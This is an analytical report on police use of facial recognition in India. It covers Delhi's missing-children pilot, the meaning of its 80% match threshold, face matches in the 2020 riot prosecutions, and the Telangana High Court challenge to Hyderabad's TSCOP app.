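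Best Practice AI's *New Delhi Police reunites 2900 children who were in temporary care institutions* gives a much more favourable account, in which a pilot of the Vision Box software recognised 2,930 missing children among photographs of 45,000 children. The pilot may have produced matches that nobody followed up, or results that the police unit in court did not count. The court record is better evidence, because the police had a strong incentive to report success to the judges but told them there had been none.

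The second figure dates from August 2019, when the court asked why the software had matched fewer than 1% of the children. Business Standard's *HC asks Delhi police to consider upgrading its facial recognition software* (2019) reports two explanations given to the court. The child development ministry blamed the software, saying it was so poor that it sometimes matched missing boys with girls. The police said the database covered missing children from only a few states.

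These explanations point to different faults. If the database contains a photograph of only one missing child in a hundred, even a perfect algorithm can match at most 1% of the children. Matching boys with girls suggests bad software or bad photographs, although any search without a match threshold returns the closest faces in the database, however weak the resemblance. The figure therefore shows that the scheme as a whole was failing to find children, but not how much of that failure was due to the algorithm.

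The accuracy figures of 2% and less than 1% are not comparable, because one comes from a lawyer's undefined remark and the other from a count of matched children. Project Panoptic and ThePrint's 2019 column *Indian govt's approach to facial recognition is flawed* nevertheless reported that the accuracy rate "fell" from the first to the second. The figures are also too old to describe the present system, and they may not describe the same product. The court ordered a trial of Vision Box software, whereas Project Panoptic's *The Delhi Police must stop it's facial recognition system* names a different supplier, Innefu Labs.

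### The 80% threshold

In 2020 the Internet Freedom Foundation asked Delhi Police for the system's accuracy rates, among other things, and the police refused (MediaNama 2020). They cited the Right to Information Act's exemption for "commercial confidence, trade secrets or intellectual property" (News18 2020). The foundation appealed to the Central Information Commission, which hears such disputes, and in July 2022 the police sent replies that disclosed a match threshold.

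Delhi Police treat a similarity of more than 80% as a positive result and carry out what they call "empirical investigation" before any legal action. They call a result below 80% a "false positive", but it is still subject to "due verification with other corroborative evidence". The Indian Express (2022) reviewed the replies and could not get an explanation from the police for choosing 80%.

The police use "false positive" for a match that scores below the threshold, which they may still pursue. "Weak match" would be more accurate, because a score alone cannot establish that a match is with the wrong person. Pursuing these matches undermines the threshold, which protects people from false matches only if the police discard whatever falls below it. Anushka Jain, a lawyer at the foundation, objected that anyone who looks even slightly like a suspect could stay under investigation.

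Several newspapers mistook the 80% figure for the system's accuracy. Biometric Update's *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* (2022) made a similar mistake and later corrected it. National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused* explained that the figure measures similarity, not how often the software is right. Some police officers share the confusion; one told Niyogi in 2025 that the software gives "a percentage score indicating the likelihood of a match".

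A score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person, partly because the scale is arbitrary. A supplier could change the formula so that pairs of faces now scoring 80 scored 95, and adjust all other scores to keep the pairs in the same order. The software would then make the same mistakes at a threshold of 95 as it now makes at 80. An 80% threshold therefore does not show how accurate a system is without a test of how often photographs of different people score above it on that product. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's Rekognition software at an 80% threshold, and it matched pictures of 28 members of the US Congress with police mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that 80% was acceptable for photographs of objects such as hot dogs but not for identifying individuals.

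The score also doesn't reflect how likely the person was to be in the database before the search. Suppose the police search 1,000 crime-scene stills of offenders with software that misses 1% of people in the database and falsely matches 2.7% of the rest, the error rates the British test measured at its 0.80 setting (a different scale from Delhi's 80%). If 200 of the offenders are in the database, the software finds 198 of them and wrongly matches about 22 of the others, so 90% of its matches are right. If only 20 are in the database, the same software at the same threshold finds about 20 and wrongly matches 26, so 43% of its matches are right.

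### A hypothetical crowd

The problem is worse for live cameras because wanted people are far rarer among passers-by than among crime suspects. In a hypothetical crowd of 50,000 people, 20 of whom are wanted, cameras that detect 90% of the wanted people would give 18 true alerts. The number of false alerts depends on the false positive rate, which here is the share of the other 49,980 people whom the system wrongly matches.

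| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | about 500 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 18 | about 50 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 18 | about 5 | 78% |
| 0.001% | 18 | about 0.5 | 97% |

If *n* people pass, *w* of them are wanted, and the system detects a share *d* of the wanted and falsely matches a share *f* of everyone else, the share of alerts that are correct is *dw* / (*dw* + *f*(*n* − *w*)). In a crowd this size, false matches far outnumber correct ones unless *f* is tiny. A supplier could truthfully advertise software as "99% accurate" on people who are not wanted, even though 29 of every 30 alerts there would be wrong.

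The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many people in the crowd are wanted. If only two of the 50,000 were wanted, a 0.1% false positive rate would still produce about 50 false alerts, but only about two true ones. A force that moves its cameras to a trade fair from a station where fugitives often pass may therefore find its alerts much less reliable, even with the same settings. The table also slightly overstates how well the stricter settings perform, because raising the match threshold to cut false alerts would normally also reduce the 90% detection rate.

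### Evidence from other systems

Low false positive rates are possible. In a US government test using an airport scenario, an Idemia algorithm identified 99.7% of people with a false identification rate of one in 100,000, according to Biometric Update. At that rate, the hypothetical crowd would cause less than one false alert.

Delhi's conditions are probably harder. Police told Niyogi that their software works in poor light, with partly covered faces and on blurred images, whereas the previous version needed clear pictures. They presented this as an improvement, and it may help an investigator who has only one poor image, but worse pictures contain less information for telling two people apart. The police did not say how often the results from such pictures were wrong.

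NIST continually compares facial recognition algorithms, but in 2022 Biometric Update could not establish whether it had ever tested the one Delhi Police use. A good NIST result would show how the version the supplier submitted performed on NIST's photographs. It would not show how accurate the system is with images from a camera on a minibus roof, or at the match threshold Delhi Police chose.

Accuracy results for one group of people may not apply to another. Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest* cites NIST's evaluation of commercial algorithms, which found that false positive rates varied between demographic groups. Marda wrote that research from around the world had found false positives especially likely for women, children, elderly people and ethnic minorities. Children were the group for whom Delhi acquired the technology, and the complaint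 about boys and girls fits that pattern, though it does not prove the cause.

The gap between Asian and White subjects in the British test suggests that Delhi's police could learn little about accuracy on Indian faces from a supplier's result on mostly White faces. The British rates themselves do not apply to Delhi, where the product, the photographs and the list are all different. A higher threshold might remove any similar gap in Delhi, as it did in Britain, but someone would first have to measure the gap on Delhi's own data.

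### What Delhi Police have not published

Delhi Police have never published a false positive identification rate for their system, at 80% or any other threshold. They also have not published a detection rate, a test on Indian faces, or results broken down by sex, age, skin tone or region. The public does not know which algorithm or version the police use, how many faces the cameras scan in a day, or how many alerts officers find to be wrong.

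In the 2022 replies, the police declined to say whether facial recognition had led to any arrests, saying that disclosure could impede investigations. They called citizens' privacy "sacrosanct" but admitted that they had not analysed how the technology affects it. The Internet Freedom Foundation says the police have not done a privacy impact assessment for Safe City either.

The police have been readier to announce successes. By August 2025, police in the North West district had arrested at least 200 suspected criminals with the system since April 2024, and reported similar numbers for the North district. The minibus had identified 407 people with criminal histories that year. The arrests are some evidence that the system finds people the police are looking for, though a count of arrests doesn't show how many alerts were wrong or how many of those people the police would have caught anyway.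 The 407 identifications are much weaker evidence, because someone with a criminal history, such as a person who served a sentence ten years ago, may not be wanted for anything.

The closest thing to an outside audit came from journalists. In September 2026, the Indian Express checked 205 of the 2,873 people the system had flagged at a protest and found that at least 25 (12%) were in jail at the time, according to the Hindi news outlet Patrika (2026). Prison records can reveal only errors involving prisoners, so the check would have missed any others. However, the journalists had picked people accused of the most serious offences, who are more likely than most to be in custody, so the proportion may not hold for the rest of the list.

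### A match as a lead

Delhi Police told the Indian Express that they treat a match only as a lead and verify each case in the field before acting on it.

The argument is strong for live cameras. In the hypothetical crowd, an officer who stopped people at random would find one wanted person in every 2,500 stops. An officer who followed up the alerts would find one in every four at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and one in every 29 at 1%. Few sources of information narrow a search that much. If officers can check an alert in two minutes with an identity card, then at the 0.1% rate about 50 people undergo a brief and perhaps humiliating stop, and the police find 18 people they want. A high share of false alerts therefore does not prove that the cameras are useless, as some critics claim.

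An officer's check of a match is a less convincing safeguard for recorded images than for live ones. When a live camera flags someone, an officer can ask the person for identification and settle the matter on the spot. An officer who matches a face in old footage has to find out whether that person was there months earlier, and the person may be unable to prove they were not. The officer also starts with a picture of someone the system selected for looking like the suspect. A second officer's recognition of the same face adds little if that officer already knows the result. Corroboration would have to come from another source, such as phone location records or a witness who has not seen the match.

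The police have not published a standard for field verification or any record of its outcomes. At least one investigation appears to have relied on the software for more than leads. According to the Pulitzer Center, the officer in charge of a murder case from the 2020 Delhi riots said his team had identified all the accused with facial recognition and image-enhancement tools.

### Whether the system is suitable

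At the suitability stage of the proportionality test, a court asks whether a measure furthers its aim. This does not require much accuracy, since a system that is wrong three times out of four can still help the police catch wanted people. A court would probably accept, on the arrest figures alone, that live cameras in North Delhi have a rational connection with that aim. The false alerts matter more at the later stages, where the court asks whether officers could do as well by other means and whether the gain justifies scanning everyone else.

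The police have used the system for several aims, and success in one does not establish suitability for another. Arrests for snatching do not show that the system finds missing children, or that flagging people with old convictions at a trade fair prevents crime. The police have offered no evidence for the latter claim. A court applying the suitability test rigorously would ask for the aim of each use, the list searched, the match threshold, and the number of true and false alerts on Delhi's own cameras. The police have not published this information for most uses, though they may hold it internally and could then supply it in an affidavit.

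In August 2019, when the system had matched fewer than 1% of the children it was meant to find, the High Court told the police to find out whether a newer version was available and the child development ministry to connect more states to the database. The judges could instead have asked whether the system was a suitable means of finding the children at all.

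## Facial recognition in the 2020 Delhi riots prosecutions

Communal riots in northeast Delhi killed 53 people in February 2020, amid protests over a law that gave some non-Muslim migrants a faster route to Indian citizenship. The police opened more than 750 cases. In a 2022 reply to a right-to-information request, they admitted that they had used facial recognition in nearly all of them and had presented the results as evidence. The reply appears in the Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), a joint investigation with the news site The Wire.

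### How many people the software identified

On 11 March 2020 Amit Shah, the Union home minister, told the lower house of Parliament that facial recognition had identified over 1,100 rioters. He said more than 300 of them had come from neighbouring Uttar Pradesh, which he took as proof of a "deep conspiracy", according to The Quint's *Facial Recognition Tech Identified 1,100 Rioters*. The next day he gave the upper house a figure of 1,922 faces. Onmanorama's *Delhi riots* (2020) reported that he gave an assurance that the police had searched driving licence and voter ID data but not Aadhaar data, and had not violated any Supreme Court guideline on privacy.

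The assurance that Aadhaar data was not used does not settle the privacy question. People provided the other photographs for driving licences and voter cards, so searching them for rioters is function creep. It also effectively puts a large share of Delhi's adults on a watchlist.

The police later claimed far fewer arrests than the minister's figures might suggest. In February 2021 the police commissioner, S.N. Shrivastava, attributed 231 of 1,818 arrests to CCTV footage, according to Security Today's *Security technology comes to police help*. ThePrint reported that the facial recognition system had matched 137 of the 231 with criminal records, and that the police had identified the other 94 through driving licence photographs. The Hindu counted those 94 as facial recognition too, which may well be right, because nobody could compare CCTV stills with a whole licence database by eye. Face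 matching therefore led to between 137 and 231 arrests, or 8% to 13% of the total.

That leaves about 1,700 identified faces unexplained. Some may have belonged to bystanders, and others may have been double counts or false matches. The police do not appear to have published how many they ruled out or why, though this information would be the closest thing to an error rate from real use. The Pulitzer Center compared the 1,922 faces with 2,619 arrests and concluded that the software had identified at least 73% of those arrested. This calculation assumes that everyone the software identified was later arrested, which the commissioner's figures contradict.

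### Three defendants in one murder case

The police collected 945 recordings from street cameras, mobile phones and media houses. They matched faces in them against criminal dossiers and other government databases, and took legal action "after corroboration with other supporting evidence", according to Businessworld's *North-East Riots Report*.

Head constable Ratan Lal died of a bullet wound after a crowd attacked police in the Chand Bagh area on 24 February 2020. The police accused 29 people in the case. The investigating officer said software had identified all of them. He told The Wire that his team used AI Vision, a facial recognition product from Innefu Labs, and Amped FIVE, which enhances images.

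According to a defence lawyer, the police used the software to compare front or side views of each suspect's face, taken from CCTV footage of nearby alleys, with three videos of the attack that onlookers had filmed. This differed from the database search that Shah had described, because the software was linking a man in an alley to a man in a crowd. The prosecution needed this link because the accused lived in the area and had ordinary reasons to be in its alleys.

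The lawyer's client, whom The Wire calls Ali, spent more than four and a half years in custody before getting bail. The police said he had thrown a stone at officers from 50 to 100 metres away. According to his lawyer, the onlooker's video showed a man in side profile wearing a black shirt and a white jacket, while the CCTV showed Ali in a different-coloured shirt and no jacket.

A second defendant, "Mohammed", spent about two years in custody, and the courts refused him bail four times. He said the man in the video was at least five inches taller and had different hair and shoes. The identification relied mainly on a white shirt and black trousers, which several other people in the footage were also wearing. Both names are pseudonyms and both accounts come mostly from the defence, so outsiders cannot check them against the court record. If the accounts are accurate, the police treated similar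 clothes as confirmation of a match but disregarded differences in clothing.

Justice Subramonium Prasad (2021) set out the evidence against a third defendant, Mohd. Ibrahim, in his Delhi High Court bail ruling, *Mohd. Ibrahim vs State (Nct Of Delhi)*. Cameras had recorded a man in a skull cap and black jacket carrying a sword at 12:02 pm. The police said they had recovered the clothes from Ibrahim's house and that phone records placed him at the scene, and two police officers had identified him. His lawyer replied that no footage showed him at the scene itself, and that his phone was in another neighbourhood until 12:47 pm, which contradicted the CCTV sighting. The Week (2021) reported that the judge refused bail and found a "pre-planned and pre-meditated conspiracy" behind the riots.

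Neither the prosecution's arguments nor the judge's list of evidence in Ibrahim's case mentions facial recognition, although the investigating officer said it had helped identify every accused. If the officer was right, the case that reached the judge included only the footage and the police witnesses, not the software that had helped identify Ibrahim. One of those witnesses, a head constable, identified Ibrahim on 31 March 2020, which the defence says was the day after his arrest.

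The consequences of a wrong match were unusually serious in this case because the government's lawyer argued that every member of an unlawful assembly is equally liable for its crimes. On that argument, software that places a man at the edge of a crowd can help support a murder charge against him.

Other defendants did better on bail. According to SabrangIndia, the High Court granted bail to seven of Ibrahim's co-accused in September 2021, refused it to two, and criticised the police for vague evidence. By July 2025, 27 of the 29 defendants had bail and a court had discharged one. In several cases, the judges who granted bail left it to the trial to settle whether the footage was authentic and its analysis valid. In the Ratan Lal case, a court did not order charges against 25 people until November 2024, according to The Pioneer's *2020 Delhi riots* (2024).

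### How a court treats a match

India has no rule of evidence specifically for facial recognition. When asked in an RTI request which legal provisions made the results admissible, Delhi Police did not name any. In practice, the prosecution has to prove the recording, the comparison and the person's identity, each by different means.

Section 65B of the Indian Evidence Act required a copy of a recording to come with a certificate explaining how it was made. Parliament replaced the Act in 2023 but kept a similar requirement. In the Delhi District Court case *State vs Ikram And Others* (2026), the prosecution produced certificates for its DVDs and called the photographer who had filmed the riot and the studio owner who had copied his video. A forensic expert testified that the files showed no sign of alteration. In an earlier case, reported by Deccan Herald, a judge refused to consider a video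 because the laboratory had not tested it for tampering. These checks can establish that a recording is genuine, but not whether the software compared the faces in it correctly.

The comparison is expert opinion, which a judge may accept or reject. Prosecutors usually rely on the government's Forensic Science Laboratory. Its examiners often cannot help when the footage is poor, and defence lawyers have begun to use this. According to LatestLaws, a bail applicant in a case unrelated to the riots argued that the laboratory's facial recognition report was inconclusive because the images were poor.

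After another riot, in Delhi's Jahangirpuri area in 2022, the police tried to solve this problem by photographing the accused in the same pose and at the same angle as the people in the CCTV footage. They took more than 25 of the accused to the laboratory for matching. Jignasa Sinha, who reported the exercise in The Indian Express, wrote that the police planned to use the images as evidence in court. Photographing the accused in a matching pose allows a fairer comparison than using an old dossier photograph, but a second comparison of the same two faces would probably repeat any mistake in the first.

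An identification parade could provide more independent evidence. A witness tries to pick the suspect out of a group of similar-looking people, and a correct choice supports the witness's later identification in court. The Wire examined court documents on at least 50 accused people and found that the police had not held a parade for any of them. A 2024 manual from the home ministry's police research bureau calls for prompt parades, but it came too late to apply to the 2020 investigations. A parade has little value when the witness is a local constable who already knows the suspect or has seen the matched photograph.

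That leaves eyewitnesses who identify the accused in court. Their evidence can support a conviction even if the software was wrong or the police never used it.

### Acquittals and convictions up to 2026

Judges have repeatedly found the video evidence too weak to identify anyone. In April 2026 a Delhi court acquitted ten people after the judge could not recognise them in the prosecution's video, according to Rediff's *Delhi Riots* (2026). In August, Judge Parveen Singh acquitted 13 others. The Pioneer's *Delhi riots case* (2026) reported that he found the CCTV footage dark and grainy, and that the forensic laboratory could not give an opinion on the faces because of the low resolution. A witness had identified two of the accused from the footage, but he had first told investigators that he had not seen the attack.

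Two more cases failed in October. One was against five men, one of whom had died. Investigators could not say where the cameras had been, and the prosecution had not formally proved the footage. The judge said the police seemed to have tried to "fill the lacuna" with late statements from two head constables, Rediff reported. In the other case, Judge Singh acquitted seven men of murdering an auto-rickshaw driver because the video was too poor to identify anyone and nothing corroborated the only police witness, but he convicted them of disobeying a prohibitory order, according to Rediff.

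Some acquittals had little to do with video. *Delhi Riots* (Thapliyal, 2026) reported that in November a court cleared five men of burning a mosque after finding the eyewitnesses unreliable. The Pulitzer Center cited media reports that over 80% of the riot cases heard by mid-2025 had ended in acquittal or discharge, and said this raised serious questions about the technology. It does, but the percentage doesn't measure the software's errors, because courts acquitted for many reasons. A defendant whom the software matched correctly can still go free if a witness lies or the police fail to prove a recording.

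The August case is better evidence about the software, because the software worked from the same image that had too few pixels for an examiner to compare the faces. The head of Pelorus Technologies, another supplier to Delhi Police, accepted that poor light in alleys affects the results.

No reported riot conviction appears to have depended on a face match. In *State vs Ikram*, the court accepted the identification of three men and convicted them of rioting and unlawful assembly in May 2026, The Patriot's *2020 Delhi riots* (2026) reported. But the police said they had caught all three at the scene, and several officers identified them in court. The police had arrested four other men in the same case using a recorded video and another suspect's interrogation, and the court discharged those four in 2022, before the trial.

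### What the defence can learn

Several lawyers told The Wire that the police have no legal duty to tell an accused person that facial recognition identified them. Ali's lawyer had to infer the method from what the prosecution said in court. An accused person receives copies of the documents the prosecution relies on, but the police can treat a facial recognition search as a lead and leave it out of the file. The defence can ask a judge to order more disclosure, but it first has to know that a search took place.

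The score and the threshold would show how strong the match was by the system's own standard. The list of other candidates may be even more useful. If Ali's face had scored 83 and a stranger's 82, the software would have given the police almost no reason to prefer Ali, and his lawyer could have asked whether they investigated the stranger. The officer who chooses from that list often has little training. The Wire found that only one of the 2,620 class periods in the national syllabus for new sub-inspectors is on facial recognition.

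### Policing and Muslim neighbourhoods

A person's chance of being filmed also depends on where the police work. In *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi* (2021), written for the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a Delhi think tank, Jai Vipra mapped ward populations onto police station areas and treated areas with few residents per station as over-policed. The lowest fifth consisted of 34 areas with fewer than 46,000 people each. She excluded 14 that had few residents or housed important government or diplomatic buildings. Nearly half of the remaining 20 had an estimated Muslim share of the population above the city average of 12.86%.

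Vipra concluded that police use of facial recognition would "almost inevitably" affect Muslims disproportionately, and recommended halting it. The study's data are too limited to justify that confidence. "Nearly half" of 20 areas is about nine, and the study gives no comparable figure for the rest of Delhi, so readers cannot tell whether nine is unusually many. The number of police stations is also only a rough guide to how many officers patrol an area, and the study did not examine facial recognition searches or arrests.

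She also obtained camera locations for a few police districts through RTI requests. The cameras were unevenly spread, but the data were too incomplete to tell whether the pattern reflected bias, so the study does not show that Muslim areas have more cameras. It also does not explain the riot arrests, because the areas it found most heavily policed were central and Old Delhi rather than the northeast. The study argues that new technology will intensify existing patterns of policing. This is plausible, and it could be tested if the police published searches and arrests by police station.

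### What a criminal trial can check

At trial, the police must defend a particular identification under cross-examination. In the riot cases, investigators had to admit that they did not know where their cameras were, and judges watched the footage themselves. Right to Information (RTI) requests have not produced evidence of that kind.

But trials come late and cover few of the people the software affects. The acquittals of late 2026 came more than six years after the riots, and Ali had spent most of that time in jail. Most of the 1,922 people Shah counted probably never faced a charge that rested on their match, so no judge examined the match. A court that acquits finds that the prosecution has not proved its case, and the police can go on using the same software at the same threshold.

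Trial judges are also poorly placed to enforce the right to privacy. Since *Pooran Mal v. Director of Inspection* (1974), Indian courts have generally admitted relevant evidence even when officials obtained it through an illegal search. A defendant who proves that a face search had no legal basis may still see the result used against him. The judge can at least decide how much weight to give the match. He or she can order the police to produce the search log, with the score and the other candidates, and disregard the match if they kept no log.

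## The court challenge to facial recognition in Hyderabad

A constitutional petition can challenge police use of facial recognition as a whole, whereas a criminal trial tests one identification. S.Q. Masood, a social activist in Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana, filed such a petition in the Telangana High Court in December 2021. He asked the judges to stop the state's police from using the technology for any purpose. In January 2022 the court told the government to reply. The court appears not to have ruled by December 2026, though it may have made procedural orders that the press did not report.

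### The photograph and the petition

On 19 May 2021, during India's second wave of Covid-19, Masood was riding home with his father-in-law when eight to ten police officers stopped him, according to The Wire. They told him to take off his mask so they could photograph him. He refused, and they took the picture anyway, though accounts differ on whether the mask came off. Masood told South First (*How Hyderabad Police justified facial recognition surveillance*, 2023) that the officers used a tablet and also photographed several other people.

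The Record reported that Masood expected a traffic ticket, but none came. Later that month he sent the police commissioner a legal notice asking which law allowed the photograph, how long the police would keep it and who could see it. The commissioner did not answer, and Masood's Right to Information (RTI) requests produced no explanation either. He then filed a court petition that the Internet Freedom Foundation had helped draft.

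Masood could not show that anyone had run his picture through facial recognition software, and had only what Bar and Bench called an "apprehension" that they had. The police had refused to provide the information that would have shown whether they did, and a public interest petition does not depend on whether the software was used on one person's photograph.

His main argument was about legality. A restriction on privacy needs a specific law that sets out when the police may intrude and what safeguards apply, and he said Telangana had none. He also argued that the state must show that its use of facial recognition is targeted and based on reasonable cause. Finally, he argued that the software's errors fall more heavily on marginalised groups, which breaches the right to equality in Article 14.

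The equality argument is the weakest of these. Pranesh Prakash, a co-founder of the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group, told The Leaflet for its article *Will Facial Recognition Technologies hasten our descent to a mass surveillance State?* that inaccuracy does not in itself violate Article 14, and that a particular deployment may be biased even if the technology is not. Masood would need error rates for Telangana's system, broken down by group, and the police have not published any.

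On 3 January 2022 Chief Justice Satish Chandra Sharma and Justice Abhinand Kumar Shavili issued notice, formally calling on the other side to respond. Masood had also asked them to suspend use of the technology until they decided the case. There is no sign that they did, and the police have kept using it.

### TSCOP and the databases behind it

The case concerns TSCOP, an app that Telangana's police use on their phones and tablets. They added facial recognition to it in 2018. An officer photographs someone or uploads a picture, and the software compares it with photographs in CCTNS, the national network of police records. According to Deccan Herald, those photographs showed offenders, wanted and missing people, and arrested people whose pictures had appeared in the media.

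The app does much more than match faces. *Inside Telangana's black box policing app TS-COP that got hacked*, a News Minute column by the researcher Srinivas Kodali, lists 54 services from a 2018 press release. Officers can look up a suspect by Aadhaar number, vehicle or ration card, follow a vehicle through toll gates, and open a "360-degree profile" compiled from several databases. Kodali is a fierce critic of the app, but his list matters for the balancing stage of the proportionality test because a wrong match can attach another person's whole file to the man in front of the officer.

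There is little evidence on the app's accuracy. In January 2022 an official demonstrated it by scanning a female reporter's face, and it returned five possible matches from the state's criminal database, three of them men (Jain 2022, *Police in India are using facial recognition software to enforce COVID restrictions*, Associated Press). One demonstration is not enough to estimate an error rate, but this one suggests that the app returned the closest faces in the database even when the resemblance was poor.

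Hyderabad's police commissioner said in 2018 that officers had matched suspects' photographs in 287 cases that year and that this had helped them solve 19, or about one in 15, The Hindu reported. The other matches may still have been correct, since the software can recognise someone with an old conviction who has committed no new crime.

### The cameras and Amnesty's map

Counts of Hyderabad's cameras vary widely. In reply to an RTI request from Masood, officials reported 10,597 cameras in the city, 4,402 of them not working. ThePrint's *Amnesty flags CCTV surveillance 'risk' in Hyderabad* put the number at over 370,000 in 2021, and Jain reported nearly 700,000 in and around the city in 2022. The larger figures probably include cameras owned by shops and residents. In July 2026 the police counted 2,306 working cameras in their Safe City project and 862 more being installed (Srinivas 2026,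 *Anand Reviews Safe City Project, Focuses on AI, Smart Surveillance*).

Amnesty International, working with the Internet Freedom Foundation and the free speech group Article 19, estimated how much of two Hyderabad neighbourhoods, Kala Pathar and Kishan Bagh, was within view of outdoor cameras. Volunteers recorded every visible outdoor camera. Police documents specified cameras of at least two megapixels, and the researchers used this to derive a viewing radius of at least 30 metres.

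| Neighbourhood | Area surveyed (sq m) | Area in view (sq m) | Share in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kala Pathar | 988,124 | 530,864 | 53.7% |
| Kishan Bagh | 764,208 | 513,683 | 67.2% |

Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan Hyderabad* puts camera coverage of Kishan Bagh at 62.7%, but the areas it reports give 67.2%, so someone may have swapped two digits. Its percentages roughly measure how much of two neighbourhoods the cameras can see, but they are a poor measure of where software could recognise a passer-by. The volunteers who recorded the cameras had no way to know which ones fed face-matching software. A camera that sees a person 30 metres away also can't necessarily identify them. A two-megapixel picture is usually 1,920 pixels wide. With a 90-degree lens, the scene at that distance is 60 metres across and a face is about five pixels wide, which is far too small for a useful template.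 A narrower lens would show the face in more detail but cover less ground.

Amnesty's video researchers found footage closer to Masood's complaint. It showed dozens of incidents between November 2019 and July 2021 in which Hyderabad police appeared to photograph people in the street with tablets and refused to explain why.

### What the police told the court

C.V. Anand, then Hyderabad's police commissioner, answered the petition in an affidavit that became public around the start of 2023. He described facial recognition as a standalone tool that officers use on a person "moving under suspicious circumstances" or suspected of involvement in a crime, and to identify missing people and dead bodies. He argued that it does not infringe the public's privacy because it has no mechanism for tracking them. He also said that only authorised officers can run a search and that the system automatically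 records who ran it.

Anand also denied that the software was linked to the city's cameras, but he accepted that officers could match camera footage against the face database "in specific cases", according to MediaNama (2023). His force had shown Associated Press journalists a closer link between the two. Jain reported that police at the command centre could pair pictures from a mugshot database with facial recognition software and scan camera footage for known criminals nearby. Anand himself said the city had bought several hundred facial recognition cameras.

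His public statements were even less consistent. At a press conference in December 2022 he said, "We don't use FRS [facial recognition system] as it amounts to human rights violation," although his affidavit defended the tool as lawful. He may have meant live scanning of crowds, but he did not say so.

### The defence and the requirement of legality

The affidavit cited several sources of legal authority. None of them plainly covers what happened to Masood.

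| Authority cited | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Section 149, Code of Criminal Procedure | A duty to prevent offences for which police can arrest without a warrant | Any rule on photographs, databases or matches |
| Identification of Prisoners Act 1920 | Photographs of convicted and arrested people | Passers-by |
| Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022 | Wider collection of data from convicts and others | Anything the police did in 2021 |
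| Public safety act of 2013 | CCTV cameras | Matching the faces they record |
| Delhi High Court, Sadhan Haldar's case | Tracing missing children | Checking suspects |

A face search compares a new photograph with those stored in a database. The 1920 Act gives the police reasonable authority for many of the stored photographs, because it lets them photograph prisoners. That authority does not necessarily extend to photographing a man on his way home to compare him with those prisoners. The Internet Freedom Foundation argued that the Act does not allow the police to photograph people who have been neither arrested nor convicted. Haldar's case is an even weaker authority, because a Delhi ruling does not bind the Telangana court.

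That leaves Section 149, a general duty that the state can always cite when no specific law exists. The best argument for relying on it is that TSCOP, as Anand described it, is much narrower than live facial recognition. If the app only speeds up the old practice of comparing a suspect with police photographs, a court might well accept its use on a man running from a burgled house.

Anand's account of when officers photograph people is harder to accept in Masood's case. He told the court that officers from the Mirchowk police station had been checking compliance with Covid rules and had booked 44 people, but not Masood, according to The News Minute's *No mass surveillance using facial recognition in Hyderabad, top cop tells HC*. If so, the police had no recorded suspicion of him. Either officers photograph people outside the "suspicious circumstances" that Anand described, or the picture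 of Masood had nothing to do with facial recognition. The police could have cleared this up by saying what they did with the picture, but press accounts of the affidavit mention no such explanation.

The larger difficulty is that the limit to suspects appears in an affidavit, not in a law. Nobody has defined suspicious circumstances, and a later commissioner can abandon the limit without asking the legislature. *Hyderabad Police To Roll Out AI Command Centres* (Farooq, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Hyderabad's current commissioner, V.C. Sajjanar, said new command vehicles would count the people in a crowd and use facial recognition to identify offenders. Identifying offenders this way requires scanning everyone else in the crowd, so the police already seem to be abandoning the limit.

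An officer said in 2021 that the police delete pictures that match nobody, but no published rule requires this, and the people in the pictures cannot check. Anand assured the court of "adequate safeguards" more than a year before hackers broke into the police app TSCOP in 2024. The app had passwords visible in plain text, and the breach may have exposed facial images of suspects and police officers, according to Biometric Update's *Lax security, procurement alleged behind Indian police facial recognition app breach*.

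Masood therefore has a strong case that the police lacked legal authority to search the faces of people like him. His request for a complete ban is more ambitious. A ban would also stop the police from using facial recognition to identify dead bodies, which intrudes on almost nobody's privacy. Judges may prefer to write interim rules, as the Supreme Court did for phone tapping.

### The death of Khadeer Khan

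Police in the Telangana town of Medak detained Mohammed Khadeer Khan, a labourer in his thirties, over the theft of a chain. He died in a Hyderabad hospital on 16 February 2023, two weeks after they released him. In a video from his hospital bed, he said officers had hung him upside down for two hours and beaten him. The police denied torturing him.

The two sides also disagree about how long he was in custody. Khan said the police held him from 29 January to 2 February and told him to declare that he had spent only one night in custody. The district police chief said officers brought him in on 2 February and released him the next day, according to ThePrint's *Row over 'custodial torture death' in Telangana*.

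Nobody disputes that camera footage led the police to Khan, or that he was the wrong man. The district chief and her deputy both said that he resembled the thief in the footage. The use of facial recognition is only alleged, and the district chief denied using any such software. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana* raised the possibility and took her remark about similar facial features as a hint of it, but acknowledged that it was unclear how the police had identified Khan. AI Incident Database's *Incident 483* nevertheless states, based on one report, that police misidentified him "using facial recognition".

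His wife's account suggests that the software did not identify Khan. According to The News Minute's *Telangana custodial death victim was wrongly picked up through 'CCTV identification'*, she said the police told her that the thief had covered his face with a handkerchief and that the hair on the back of his head looked like Khan's. A face-matching program cannot match the back of a head. Police also said that Khan had been involved in two property offences, in 2018 and 2019, so a local officer could have remembered him. But those cases also make it likely that his photograph was in the database, and an unnamed sub-inspector said that officers run CCTV images through the app whenever they obtain them and treat a score above 70% as a good match.

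An officer's visual judgment seems a more likely source of the mistake than facial recognition. If TSCOP records every search, as Anand told the High Court, the police could settle the question by checking its log for late January 2023 to see whether anyone in Medak had searched the thief's image.

Even without software, the case is relevant to the police's assurance that a match is only a lead. Officers detained a man because he resembled someone in poor footage, a lead of about the same quality as a match, before they ruled him out.

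### Five years without a ruling

The High Court opened a case about Khan's death on its own initiative on 20 February 2023, four days after he died. The government argued that his death was not a death in custody, because it came 14 days after the questioning. The judges gave the state and its police chief four weeks to reply, according to Deccan Chronicle's *HC directs TS, DGP to explain man's death*.

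Masood's petition has moved far more slowly. The court issued a notice in the first week of January 2022, and the state took most of the year to answer it. Without an interim order, the police can keep using the system in the meantime, so they lose nothing by answering late.

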